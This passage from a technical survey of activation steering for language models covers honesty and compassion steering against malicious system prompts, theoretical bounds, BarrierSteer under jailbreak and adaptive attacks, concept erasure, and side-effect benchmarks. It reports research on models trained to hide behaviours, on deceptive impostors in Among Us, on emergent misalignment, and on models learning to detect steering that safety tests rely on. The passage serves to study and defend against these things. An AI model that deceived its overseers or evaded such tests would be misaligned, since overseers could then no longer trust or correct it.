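If the edit adds a vector, this multiplies the vector by g. Suppose the probe gives 0.9 for the flawed plan in the running example. The logits then shift by +1.8, 0 and −1.8, and the harmful reply's probability falls to 0.24%, almost as low as with the full vector. If the probe gives 0.02 for the unrelated question, accuracy falls only from 80% to 79.7%. But if the probe misses a harmful case, the edit has little effect.

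The probe learns to distinguish activations for unwanted text from those for neutral text. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues train it on the average activation of each text, because they have no labels marking which tokens make a sentence toxic. They report that their method reduced toxicity with less damage to the model's other abilities than uniform steering, and that it outperformed three earlier methods that also adapt to the input.

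Feedback control goes further and recomputes the edit at every layer for each new token. In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) set a target for the projection at each layer, in proportion to the usual gap between wanted and unwanted activations there. The edit is

u = (target − v̂ · h) · K v̂

If the target is 6 and the current projection is 2, the shortfall is 4. At the next token the projection may be 5.5, which makes the edit an eighth as large. If the projection is above the target, the edit lowers it.

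The matrix K accounts for how later layers will transform the edit. To calculate it, Skifstad and colleagues approximate each layer as a linear function near typical activations. They found that these approximations look similar across activations in the same layer, so they can compute K once and reuse it. The correction at each token then takes little extra time.

### A test with honesty and compassion

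In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) compared a fixed edit with two selective ones on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B. They used malicious system prompts (instructions that come before the user's message) to make the models misbehave, then measured how far steering could undo the effect.

In the honesty scenarios, the system prompt gave the model a role and described a mistake it had made, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the user then asked about the mistake. The honest and dishonest versions of the system prompt differed only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. Herbster and colleagues used 50 scenarios to find the direction and 112 others for testing. For compassion, they used 50 emotional messages, each with compassionate and dismissive replies, and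 tested on 40 other messages.

Each direction comes from a logistic regression probe trained on activations averaged over each reply. The probe's weights give the direction v̂, and its bias gives a threshold m that separates aligned from misaligned projections. On Llama, the probe directions were nearly the same as the mean differences, with an average cosine similarity of 0.94 for honesty and 0.99 for compassion, where 1 means an identical direction. The similarity was 0.80 for honesty on Qwen, where the two groups overlapped more.

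Their three methods use this direction differently. Below, ρ is the projection of a token's activation and α is the strength.

- Fixed steering (SwFC) adds α times the average gap between aligned and misaligned projections to every token.
- Target steering (StTP) acts only if ρ is below m. It moves the projection to a target α standard deviations above the aligned average.
- Mirror steering (StMP) also acts only if ρ is below m. It adds 2α(m − ρ), so that α = 1 reflects the projection across the threshold.

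Suppose the average projection is 3 for aligned activations and −3 for misaligned ones, with a threshold of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. At the strengths the researchers chose for honesty on Llama (4, 36 and 4), the methods would move three tokens as follows:

| Projection before | Fixed | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (clearly misaligned) | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| −0.5 (just below the threshold) | 23.5 | 21 | 3.5 |
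| 2 (aligned) | 26 | 2 | 2 |

All three methods treat the clearly misaligned token alike. They differ most on tokens near the threshold, which target steering moves far and mirror steering moves only slightly.

The next table shows the results on Llama-3.3-70B. Another language model, GPT-oss-120B, rated honesty and compassion on a scale from 0 to 100. The MMLU columns give the steered model's percentage of correct answers on that test of general knowledge.

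| | Honesty | MMLU, honesty steering | Compassion | MMLU, compassion steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned prompt, no steering | 93 | 82.2 | 81 | 82.2 |
| Malicious prompt, no steering | 24 | – | 25 | – |
| Fixed | 75 | about 69 | 78 | about 75 |
| Target | 77 | 65.8 | 75 | 78.3 |
| Mirror | 62 | 78.9 | 71 | 82.1 |

Steering recovered between 55% and 77% of the honesty lost to the malicious prompt, and between 82% and 95% of the compassion. The largest loss was a 16-point fall in Llama's MMLU score under target steering for honesty. Herbster and colleagues attribute this to the honesty threshold. Llama's activations for ordinary questions lie near or below it, so target steering classifies them as dishonest and moves them all the way to the target. On Qwen, the same method lowered the MMLU score by only about 0.6 points.

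The language model judge did not detect this damage. It also scored coherence, or how fluent and well organised the text was. Every method in the table scored at least 87, compared with 95 for the honest model without steering. A steered model can therefore write well while answering many more factual questions wrongly.

On Llama, the methods that recovered more honesty or compassion also lost more on MMLU, so mirror steering may have done well on MMLU partly because it steered less. The evidence for selective steering is stronger for compassion on Qwen, where the selective methods recovered more than fixed steering (77 and 78, against 71) and lowered MMLU scores less.

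The other test was on toxicity, which none of the methods had been developed to address. When a system prompt told Llama to be abusive, all three methods restored most of the civility in its replies. But at the strength fixed steering needed to do this, the steered model's replies to ordinary instructions were preferred to the unsteered model's in only 6% of comparisons. With the selective methods, they were preferred in about half, which indicates little or no loss of quality.

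The effect of steering also depended on which tokens and which layer were edited. The results above come from steering every token, including those of the prompt. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the tokens of the reply, honesty on Llama reached only 38 to 42. They suggest that editing the prompt's activations weakens the malicious instruction before the reply begins. The best layer for honesty was layer 26 of 80 on Llama and layer 32 of 64 on Qwen, so a new model needs its own search for the best layer.

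In longer conversations, fixed steering made the models repeat themselves. Over ten turns of compassion steering on Llama, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to 18%. This share stayed stable with mirror steering. None of the methods measurably slowed generation.

### Does the honesty direction work elsewhere?

Herbster and colleagues then applied the same honesty direction in four tests that had played no part in finding it. MASK measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. In the game Among Us, impostors have to deceive the crewmates to win, and the researchers steered only the impostors. AuditBench contains models trained to hide a behaviour, which an investigating AI agent tries to uncover. The last test used a Llama model that had become emergently misaligned after the researchers fine-tuned it on risky financial data. The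 table gives percentages for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Test | No steering | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASK, honest answers | 53.6 | 81.2 | 75.5 |
| Among Us, games won by crewmates | 49 | 95 | 80 |
| AuditBench, hidden behaviours found | 42–44 | 83–91 | 83–91 |
| Emergent misalignment, honest answers on MASK | 46.2 | 79.4 | 74.6 |

Target steering for honesty lowered this model's MMLU score by 16 points, so some of the impostors in Among Us may have lost because they played badly. Herbster and colleagues instead attribute the crewmates' wins to the impostors' honesty, arguing that steering did not measurably reduce the model's abilities. The 80% result under mirror steering, which lowered the MMLU score by only about three points, is better evidence for their explanation.

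On AuditBench, the investigator found 35–39% of the hidden behaviours using the honesty-steering tool supplied with the original benchmark, fewer than without steering. The new direction came from different training examples and was applied through a different edit. The researchers credit both changes for the improvement, but the comparison does not separate their effects.

The test on the misaligned model gives some evidence on whether steering still works after later fine-tuning. Herbster and colleagues took the direction from the original model, and it still made the fine-tuned model more honest, but it only partly corrected the wider misalignment. Fine-tuning had raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%, and steering lowered it to 24.2% with the target method and 20.8% with the mirror method.

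## What activation editing can guarantee, and what it costs

Herbster and colleagues had to search for a good steering strength and then measure the damage. A theory could predict how much a vector of a given strength improves behaviour and how much it reduces helpfulness. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) prove a bound on each in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*.

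### A lower bound on good behaviour

Wolf and colleagues sort answers into good and bad. The behaviour score B is the probability of a good answer minus that of a bad one, so it runs from −1 to +1, as in Behavior Expectation Bounds. If B₀ is the score without steering, their first theorem states that for one-token answers

B ≥ tanh(Δλ · r + arctanh(B₀))

Here r is the steering strength, λ is the distance the final activation moves per unit of strength, and Δ is the margin by which the edit separates good answers from bad ones. The function tanh rises from −1 to +1 and is almost linear around 0. Because arctanh is its inverse, the bound equals B₀ at r = 0.

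Suppose a model gives a good answer 25% of the time and a bad one 75% of the time, so B₀ = −0.5. With Δλ = 1, a strength of 1 gives a bound of about 0.42, which means good answers at least 71% of the time. A strength of 2 raises the bound to about 0.90, or good answers at least 95% of the time.

These figures are too optimistic, because the theorem has Δλ where the last line of its proof has Δλ/2. The Δλ/2 is correct because the edit raises the logit of every good answer by at least Δλ · r more than that of any bad answer, which multiplies the odds of a good answer by at least exp(Δλ · r). At r = 1, a strength of 1 therefore raises odds of 1:3 to at least 2.72:3, which guarantees a B of only −0.05. A strength of 2 guarantees 0.42, and a guarantee of 0.90 takes a strength of 4.

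The running example agrees with the proof. Adding (2, 0) to the final activation raised the probability of the honest reply from 50% to 89%. If both other replies count as bad, B rises from 0 to 0.78. The margin is 1 and the edit has length 2, so the proof gives a lower bound of 0.76 on B, which holds. The result as stated gives a lower bound of 0.96, which B doesn't reach.

In either version, the bound approaches +1 as the strength grows. Wolf and colleagues conclude that a large enough strength produces a good answer to any adversarial prompt, whereas prompts can misalign an unsteered model. But the strength required depends on the prompt. At Δλ = 1, raising the odds of a good answer from 1:3 to 99:1 takes a strength of 5.7. If an attacker's prompt has lowered the odds to one in a million, reaching 99:1 takes 18.4. If an operator uses one strength for all prompts, the steered model is also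 a fixed model, and an attacker can look for a prompt that outweighs the vector.

Longer replies also need more strength, because a single bad token can spoil the reply. To keep the chance of a bad reply below 1% over 500 tokens, each token can have at most a 1 in 50,000 chance of going wrong. Starting from odds of 1:3 at each token, this requires a strength of about 11.9.

### The assumption behind the bound

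The bound requires a positive margin Δ. Each possible answer has a row of weights in the output layer, and the edit moves the final activation in some direction. The row for every good answer must lie at least Δ farther along that direction than the row for every bad answer. This must hold for every query and, in longer replies, at every token.

Wolf and colleagues find it plausible that the edit separates good answers from bad ones at the output, because engineers compute steering vectors from contrasts between good and bad text. However, those contrasts separate activations in the middle layers, which does not ensure separation at the output.

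A single exception can reverse the effect of strong steering. Suppose the harmful reply's row in the running example were (2, 1) instead of (−1, 1), with its initial probability still 5%. The edit would then favour the harmful reply even more than the honest one:

| Edit | Honest | Flattering | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 45.0% | 5.0% |
| (1, 0) | 62.4% | 20.7% | 16.9% |
| (2, 0) | 53.7% | 6.5% | 39.7% |
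| (4, 0) | 15.4% | 0.3% | 84.3% |

Wolf and colleagues also prove a version that tolerates such exceptions if they are improbable before steering. This version holds only up to a maximum steering strength, so engineers can no longer counter a stronger attack by steering harder.

They tested the assumption directly on only three harmful instructions per model. For each, they took the 40 most probable tokens with steering as the good answers and the 40 most probable without it as the bad answers, then measured how far apart the edit pushed the two groups. The groups' averages moved apart, but this can happen even if some bad answers lie on the wrong side. The choice of tokens also favours the assumption, because tokens that become probable under steering are largely those whose logits the edit raises.

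Other evidence counts against a margin that holds for every query. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which the effect of steering varied widely and was often absent. In Panickssery and colleagues' experiment, adding the sycophancy vector lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer, so on some questions the edit must have had the opposite of its intended effect. Steering can also make behaviour worse on some inputs even when it improves the average.

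The overall behaviour of the models fits the theory better. Wolf and colleagues steered Llama 2 13B towards refusing harmful requests and rejecting racist statements, and steered its chat version the opposite way. The scores followed tanh-shaped curves, and a steering strength of 2.5 was enough to reverse the models' typical behaviour. The fitted values of Δλ ranged from 0.5 to 3, well above the team's earlier estimates of 0.1 to 0.4 from the logits.

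The smooth curve for harmful requests is weaker evidence than it looks. The software always picked the most probable token, so the model's response to each instruction switched from one behaviour to the other at a particular editing strength. The curve mainly shows how those strengths varied across 100 instructions.

### The cost in helpfulness

The second theorem concerns questions unrelated to the steered behaviour. It assumes that the vector shifts the logits of the most likely answers at random, raising some wrong answers relative to the right one and lowering others. Under this assumption, small shifts nearly cancel out.

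Suppose the right answer has a probability of 80% and two wrong answers have 10% each. If steering shifts the wrong answers' logits by +0.5 and −0.5, the right answer falls to 78.0%. With shifts of +1 and −1, it falls to 72.2%. Doubling the strength has multiplied the loss by about four, from 2.0 points to 7.8. In general, the probability of a right answer is at most

P₀ / [P₀ + (1 − P₀) · a · (1 + c²r²/2)]

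where P₀ is its probability without steering, c measures the random shifts per unit of strength, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that loosens the bound. With P₀ = 0.8, a = 0.45 and c = 0.5, the limit is 90% at r = 0, 86% at r = 2 and 40% at r = 10.

Wolf and colleagues infer that weak steering does little damage for its benefit, because good behaviour improves in proportion to the strength while the damage grows only with its square. An upper limit on helpfulness shows that strong steering must do damage, but it cannot establish that weak steering does little, because the true probability of a right answer may lie far below the limit even when steering is weak. If a vector pushes directly against the right answer, helpfulness initially falls in proportion to the strength. The theorem also excludes questions on which every wrong answer shifts the same way relative to the right one, which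 happens about one time in five when there are ten likely answers.

The evidence that activations can be edited at some strengths with little loss of performance comes from measurements. On questions about international law, medical genetics and computer science, the average probability of the right answer was highest near zero strength and fell roughly quadratically from there in either direction. The loss was still moderate at a strength of 2.5. At very high strengths, accuracy approached the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Performance on programming tasks followed a similar pattern.

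### Steering into a learned safe region

Engineers can also mark out a safe region of activation space and correct only the activations that leave it. An earlier method, SaP, bounds the region with flat surfaces, each a linear classifier, and searches for a nearby safe activation by gradient descent. BarrierSteer, by Tran and colleagues, uses curved boundaries and replaces the search with a formula.

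To learn the boundaries, Tran and colleagues collect a model's replies to adversarial prompts, label each reply safe or unsafe with a classifier, and record the activation at layer 20 for every token. Each activation gets the label of its whole reply, even if the token itself is harmless. This gives about 2.75 million labelled activations per model. They use these to train four small neural networks, called barrier functions, that each turn an activation into a number. All four numbers should be zero or higher for a safe activation, and at least one should be negative for an unsafe one.

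A smooth version of the minimum merges the four numbers b₁ to b₄ into one:

b = −(1/κ) ln Σ exp(−κ bₖ)

The merged number is never higher than the lowest of the four, so if it is at least zero, all four barriers are satisfied. The setting κ determines how closely the merged number follows the minimum.

Let h be the current activation, h_prev the activation at the previous token, and u₀ = h − h_prev the move between them. If a barrier fails, the software looks for the move u closest to u₀ that satisfies

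∇b(h) · u + α · b(h) ≥ 0

Here ∇b(h) is the gradient of b with respect to the activation. If b(h) is −2 and the strength α is 0.5, the condition requires a move that raises b by at least 1, as estimated from the gradient. The closest such move is

u = u₀ + (shortfall / ‖∇b(h)‖²) · ∇b(h)

where the shortfall is the required rise minus the rise that u₀ would produce, or zero if that is negative. The software replaces h with h_prev + u.

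For example, suppose b is 3 minus the first number of a two-number activation, so the activation is safe when that number is at most 3. The activation moves from (4, 1) to (5, 2), further outside the safe region. With α = 0.5, the formula changes the move from (1, 1) to (−1, 1), and the new activation is (3, 2), exactly on the boundary. With α = 0.01, the move becomes (−0.02, 1) and the new activation is (3.98, 2), which is still outside. This smaller correction lowers the first number by 1.02, of which 1 comes from cancelling the latest step in the unsafe direction.

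Under the theorem, an activation inside the region stays inside, and one outside moves towards it, with the violation multiplied by at most e^(−α) at each step. At α = 0.01, the value in the main experiments, this guarantees a reduction of only about 1% per token. The proof treats the change in activation from one token to the next as smooth motion. This is a rough approximation, since the activation for a comma may be far from that for the noun before it.

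The measured effect was much larger than the theorem promises. The table gives percentages before and after BarrierSteer.

| Model | Nine known attacks succeed | Adaptive attack succeeds | Harmless prompts refused | GSM8K accuracy (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70 → 53 | 28.0 → 32.0 | 74.2 → 73.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74 → 20 | 20.4 → 21.0 | 64.2 → 62.6 |
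| Llama2-7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72 → 2 | 41.6 → 43.4 | 20.9 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62 → 25 | 27.6 → 29.4 | 24.9 → 13.0 |

The training data came from the same nine known attacks as the test, although the test used different harmful requests. The adaptive attack, which optimises its prompts against the steered model, was not used in training. It succeeded more than half the time against Gemma, with large differences between runs, so the near-zero success rates for known attacks are weak evidence of protection against a determined attacker.

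The corrections may not have caused the drop in Qwen's mathematics score. The score was just as low at a tenth of the strength, and Qwen also scored between 12% and 13% with three other steering methods. Stronger steering had clearer drawbacks. Raising α from 0.01 to 1 cut the adaptive attack's success on Qwen from 25% to 3%, but it also raised refusals of harmless prompts from 29% to 77% and lowered MMLU accuracy from 56% to 38%.

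Tran and colleagues also tested whether the gain came only from detecting unsafe activations. On Gemma, they used the same barriers to decide when to apply a fixed edit. Known attacks still succeeded 18.2% of the time when the edit added a vector and 12.5% when it projected out a direction, compared with 0% for BarrierSteer, so the adaptive correction matters too. Curving the boundaries also helped, but by less. With one barrier for each of 14 categories of harm, linear boundaries cut harmful replies from Qwen from 22.8% to 2.9%, and curved ones cut them to 0.9%. The formula takes 2.4 milliseconds per corrected token, compared with 191 for SaP's search.

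Tran and colleagues state that the method gives no worst-case guarantee. They trained the barriers on a finite sample, and an activation that the barriers accept at layer 20 can still lead to harmful text after the remaining layers process it. As in InferenceGuard's test, the same model judged harm for the method and scored the results, so the scores leave out any harm it overlooks.

### What concept erasure proves

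Concept erasure aims to remove information instead of steering towards a behaviour. For example, after the edit, a classifier should be unable to tell from an activation whether a text is about a man or a woman. *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, solves this problem for linear classifiers.

Its main theorem is that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. This holds for convex losses, including the logistic loss that engineers use to train probes. With such a loss, a linear classifier's average loss over a class is at least its loss at the class's average activation. If all classes share one average, the classifier can therefore do no better than to give its prediction at that point for every input, which is a constant guess.

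LEACE makes the averages equal with the smallest possible edit, measured by the mean squared change. For two classes, its formula reduces to

h_new = h − d · [dᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d]

where d is the difference between the class averages, μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary in each direction. The fraction measures the concept in the way a good probe would, giving less weight to noisy directions. The edit then moves the activation along d.

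Suppose d is (1, 1), μ is zero, and the two numbers in an activation are uncorrelated, with variances of 1 and 9. An ordinary projection changes (0, 3) to (−1.5, 1.5). LEACE gives less weight to the second number because its variance is higher, so it changes the activation only to (−0.3, 2.7). Both edits make the class averages equal, but the mean squared change is 5 for the projection and 1.8 for LEACE.

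The guarantee is narrower than the phrase "no linear classifier can recover the concept" suggests. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank the classes when their averages are equal. Suppose one group always scores 0 and the other scores 1 three quarters of the time and −3 otherwise. Both groups average 0, so logistic regression gives the score zero weight. If the groups are equally large, a threshold of 0.5 still classifies 87.5% of cases correctly.

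Non-linear layers can recover even more. Suppose an activation h is −1 or +1 equally often in one group and always 0 in the other. The averages are equal, so LEACE changes nothing. But one neuron can compute max(0, h) and another max(0, −h). Their sum is 1 for the first group and 0 for the second. A language model's feed-forward networks compute functions of this kind, so the layers after the edit can restore the concept in a form that the output layer can use. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an example in which a curved boundary still separates two groups after LEACE.

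To limit this, engineers can apply LEACE at every layer in turn, which is called concept scrubbing. Each layer then starts from activations without a linear trace of the concept, but non-linear traces can pass through. Engineers hope that models store most concepts linearly, but the theorem does not prove this, and it has to be tested by experiment. The averages also come from a particular set of texts and may differ again on other prompts. Erasure also does not produce good behaviour by itself. For example, removing the information about whether a statement is true would not make a model honest.

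### Side effects in recent benchmarks

Tests of a steering method usually focus on the behaviour it targets. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning for comparison, on two Gemma-2 models. They measured not only how strongly each method brought out a target concept but also how it affected fluency, knowledge, mathematics, bias and other qualities.

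No activation-steering method brought out the target more strongly than prompting without causing more side effects overall. Side effects generally grew with strength. The table shows some of the results for the 2-billion-parameter model, on scales from 0 to 2. The gain and the first two losses are for English prompts, and the last column averages four other languages.

| Method | Gain in target concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Loss of relevance, other languages |
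|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| Learned vectors with adaptive strength, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.61 |

The mean-difference vector had the smallest gain and damaged fluency most, but it reached a large share of its full effect with only a few examples. In other languages, most methods still brought out the concept, although relevance fell more for 11 of the 13 methods compared.

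The comparison may be somewhat unfair to simple vectors. Methods that edit one layer had to use layer 20, although the best layer varies between models and behaviours. The 500 concepts came from a list of sparse-autoencoder features, not alignment problems. Prompting is also weaker when the prompt contains malicious instructions, as in Herbster and colleagues' tests.

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) tested five steering methods on three models and measured changes in behaviours that the steering did not target. It summarised this drift as the root mean square of all the changes, so improvements count as drift too. For example, changes of +3 and −4 points give a drift of about 3.5, whereas their average is only −0.5 because they mostly cancel out.

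Scores for social behaviours, such as avoiding sycophancy, fell the most, by up to 76%. Some of the worst figures came from deliberately adversarial interventions, but interventions meant to improve a model also had side effects. For example, steering against hallucination moved political answers to the left in one model and to the right in another. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2 points on average, so a team that tests only reasoning could miss most of the damage.

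The intended effects were uneven too. Two methods made Llama-3.1-8B much less likely to invent facts, but no method did much to reduce this kind of hallucination in Gemma-2-2B or the Qwen models. Steering against bias closed less than 20% of the gap to a perfect score.

Siu and colleagues tried two ways of limiting the drift. The first discards any combination of layer and strength that moves the next-token distribution on ordinary prompts by a KL divergence of more than 0.1. Without this filter, drift often more than doubled. The second steers only when a prompt's activations resemble those of the target cases. This method usually improved the balance between effect and drift but did not eliminate drift. It worked poorly for bias because the test prompts were so similar to ordinary ones that the software steered too often.

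Li and colleagues found that vectors meant for harmless purposes can also weaken a model's refusals. Tests of a new vector must therefore include safety behaviours that seem unrelated to its purpose.

### Can a model detect steering?

Researchers also use steering in safety tests, for example to bring out behaviour that a model might be hiding. These tests usually assume that the model cannot tell that someone has edited its activations. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained models to detect such edits.

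Steering can be detected in principle because the added vector can shift activations by more than they ordinarily vary. Suppose the projection of activations onto the vector normally has a standard deviation of 1, and steering adds 4 to it. A threshold halfway between the steered and unsteered averages would then miss about 2% of edits and falsely flag about 2% of normal inputs.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa fine-tuned seven models on 500 concepts. In half of the training examples, they injected a concept's vector and taught the model to name the concept. The rest included random vectors, misleading prompts and inputs without an injection. They tested the models on 121 new concepts. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of the injections and named the right concept 71.2% of the time. None of the models reported an injection on unedited inputs. Before training, the seven models detected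 between 0% and 8% of injections.

The ability was uneven. Llama 3 8B detected only 43% of injections. Gemma 2 9B detected almost none at strengths below 1 but over 90% at a strength of 2. Its success also depended on how closely a vector resembled those in training. For vectors computed in other ways, it detected 64% to 96% of those with a cosine similarity of about 0.7 or more to the training type, and at most 9% of those below 0.3. It had learned to recognise directions similar to those in training and would miss many other edits.

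Learning to detect steering did not help the models resist it. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five of them towards wrong answers to factual questions, the trained versions gave the intended wrong answer 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the originals. This was partly because strong steering made the original models write nonsense, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer.

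The training also lowered Gemma's accuracy from 74% to 51% on MMLU and from 83% to 13% on GSM8K. Applying the fine-tuning update at 90% of its size preserved detection and brought accuracy back up to 58% on MMLU and 33% on GSM8K. Qwen 2.5 32B's compliance with harmful requests rose from 1% to 23% even without steering, consistent with other evidence that fine-tuning erodes safety.

These models learned to detect steering because researchers trained them to, and the low detection rates beforehand suggest that ordinary training seldom makes models reliable at it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa also cite Pearson-Vogel and colleagues (2026), who found that models without this training can show internal signs of detection, which their final layers suppress. A low rate of reported detections therefore does not prove that a model's computations are unaffected by the fact of being steered. Researchers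 who rely on steering in a safety test can check for detection by injecting vectors of known strength and asking the model about them, but they also need to look for signs of it in the model's activations.

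## How the three stages compare, substitute for each other and combine

The three stages partly overlap. Engineers can store some activation edits in the weights, and decoding software can reproduce much of the effect of fine-tuning without changing the model. Where two methods do the same job, the choice depends on cost, access and how easily someone can undo the change.

### A steering vector as a change to the weights

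Many steps in a model multiply an activation h by a matrix W and add a bias b, a fixed list of numbers. Suppose the software then adds a steering vector v at strength m. As Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Steering Works*, this is the same as changing the bias:

Wh + b + m·v = Wh + (b + m·v)

An engineer can therefore add m·v to the stored bias, delete the steering code and get the same outputs. In the running example, adding (2, 0) to the final activation shifted the three logits by +2, 0 and −2. Adding those three numbers to the output layer's bias has the same effect. The match is exact only if the software adds the same vector at every token. An edit that skips the user's prompt, or that uses a probe to set its strength, has no equivalent bias.

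Fine-tuning can also change W, which makes its effect vary with the activation but requires adjusting many more numbers than steering does. In a step with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers and LoRA at a common size (rank 8) adjusts about 65,500, while a steering vector has 4,096.

Xu and colleagues trained all three kinds of change on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, then scaled each one up and down. They used pairs of opposite answers to the same prompt, such as a positive and a negative restaurant review. Preference is the log of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, and utility is the log-odds that the model gives either answer. If the positive review has a 30% probability and the negative one 10%, preference is 1.1 and utility is −0.4. If steering changes these to 24% and 1%, preference rises to 3.2 and utility falls to −1.1.

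All three kinds of change showed a similar pattern. Preference first rose in proportion to the strength and then levelled off, while utility was highest near zero strength and fell as steering grew stronger in either direction. The utility measure is crude, though, because it counts only the two prepared answers, so any other sensible answer lowers it as much as gibberish does.

Adding a vector still cannot reproduce every change that can be made during decoding. Decoding software can add a different number to every logit, whereas an edit to the final activation can shift logits only in patterns that the output layer allows. In the running example, the exponential tilt with the true rewards raises the honest reply's logit by 1 relative to the flattering reply's, and the flattering reply's by 3 relative to the harmful reply's. Any edit to the activation changes both gaps by the same amount,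 so no edit can match the tilt exactly. Adding (1, 0) gives the honest reply 74.4%, close to the tilt's 75.0%, but leaves the harmful reply at 1.0% instead of 0.14%. A real model has a few thousand numbers in its final activation and often more than 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so an edit cannot produce most patterns of shifts.

### Where weight updates and activation edits match

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that an activation edit can closely match a small fine-tuning update if the edit can depend on the activation. Suppose a toy layer with weight w and activation h outputs w·h², and w = 1. At h = 2, the output is 4. Raising w by 0.01 gives 4.04, and raising h by 0.01 instead gives 4.0401. At h = 1, however, raising h by only 0.005 closely matches the same change in w. No fixed shift in h works in both cases, but adding 0.5% of h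 does.

This match is first-order, so it ignores products of small changes and breaks down for large ones. If w rises by 1 at h = 2, the output is 8, but the corresponding shift raises h to 3 and gives 9.

The place of the edit matters too. An edit before a feed-forward network cannot reproduce every change to the network's last matrix, but an edit after it can. Adila and colleagues edit later still, once the model has added the network's output to the activation it started from. Their edit is

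h_new = h + W₂W₁h

where W₁ reduces the activation to eight numbers and W₂ expands them again. They train both matrices at every layer, on the same examples as fine-tuning would use. On four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and six tests of reasoning, mathematics and long inputs, average accuracy came within 0.2 to 0.9 points of full fine-tuning. The method trained at most 0.04% as many numbers.

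This result does not extend to ordinary steering vectors. When Adila and colleagues trained a single vector per layer instead of the matrices, average accuracy was 1.7 to 4.7 points below full fine-tuning, and one model was 11.8 points below it on the long-input test. Most steering vectors for alignment are even simpler, because engineers compute them by subtraction and add them at one layer. The tests did not measure honesty or refusals.

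An edit of this form cannot match some fine-tuning updates at any size. A block's output is its input x plus the feed-forward network's contribution F(x). Fine-tuning the network's last matrix can rescale F(x) without changing x, but an edit to the block's output rescales both. Suppose F(x) is max(0, x), so that the block turns 1 into 2 and leaves −1 as it is. Fine-tuning can change the 2 to 3 without affecting the −1. To get the same 3, the edit would have to multiply the output by 1.5, which would also change the −1 to −1.5.

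### Decoding that imitates fine-tuning

The target of fine-tuning is the reference model's probabilities multiplied by exp(reward/β). Dividing a fine-tuned model's probabilities by the reference model's therefore recovers exp(reward/β), up to a constant, and decoding software can multiply another model's probabilities by this factor. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods from 2024 that use it.

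Emulated fine-tuning takes the factor from a small model, before and after its training, and applies it to a large model that has had no such training. For each token, the software computes

score = ln p_large + ln p_small,tuned − ln p_small,reference

and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose the small model is the one in the running example, which fine-tuning moved from 50%, 45% and 5% to 75.0%, 24.8% and 0.14%. If the large model gives the three replies 60%, 35% and 5%, the combination gives them 82.2%, 17.6% and 0.13%. This is exactly the result of tilting the large model with the same reward. The models must share a vocabulary, and the software has to run all three for every token.

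Decoding-time realignment changes the strength of training after the fact. It combines the reference model and the tuned model in the proportion

p_ref^(1−λ) · p_tuned^λ

which, after normalisation, equals the tilt with β/λ in place of β. With λ = 0.5, the running example behaves as if engineers had trained it at β = 2, and the harmful reply has a probability of 0.87%. With λ = 2, it behaves as if they had used β = 0.5, and that probability falls to 0.003%. A team can therefore try several strengths without retraining. For replies longer than one token, both methods are approximate, because the software normalises at every step instead of over whole replies.

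Alignment-aware decoding, Berdoz and colleagues' own method, removes almost all of the reference model's influence. A tilted model can still give a worse reply the higher probability if that reply was common before training. For example, if the reference model gives the flattering reply 80% probability and the honest one 10%, tilting with β = 1 raises the odds of the honest reply against the flattering one only from 1:8 to 2.7:8. Alignment-aware decoding instead takes the tokens that are reasonably likely under the DPO model and picks the one whose probability rose by the largest factor in training, which in this example leads to the honest reply.

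The comparison covered four models and six preference datasets, with a reward model in place of human judges. Alignment-aware decoding scored highest in all 24 combinations. Best-of-2 beat ordinary decoding from the DPO model in 22, and emulated fine-tuning beat best-of-2 in 20. But picking the largest factor also magnifies mistakes. In the earlier example, where DPO learned from people who prefer flattery, the tuned model flatters 71% of the time and alignment-aware decoding flatters every time.

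### Prompting, fine-tuning and steering on one benchmark

The benchmark *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measures how well a method makes a model bring a given concept into its replies. A language model rates each reply from 0 to 2 for its use of the concept, its fluency and its relevance, and the score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. A reply rated 2, 1 and 1 scores 1.2, but a reply rated 0 for fluency or relevance scores 0, however strongly it expresses the concept.

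Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, list scores for 500 concepts on each of two Gemma-2 models, including those of their own method:

| Method | 2 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.73 | 1.08 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.71 | – |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.60 |
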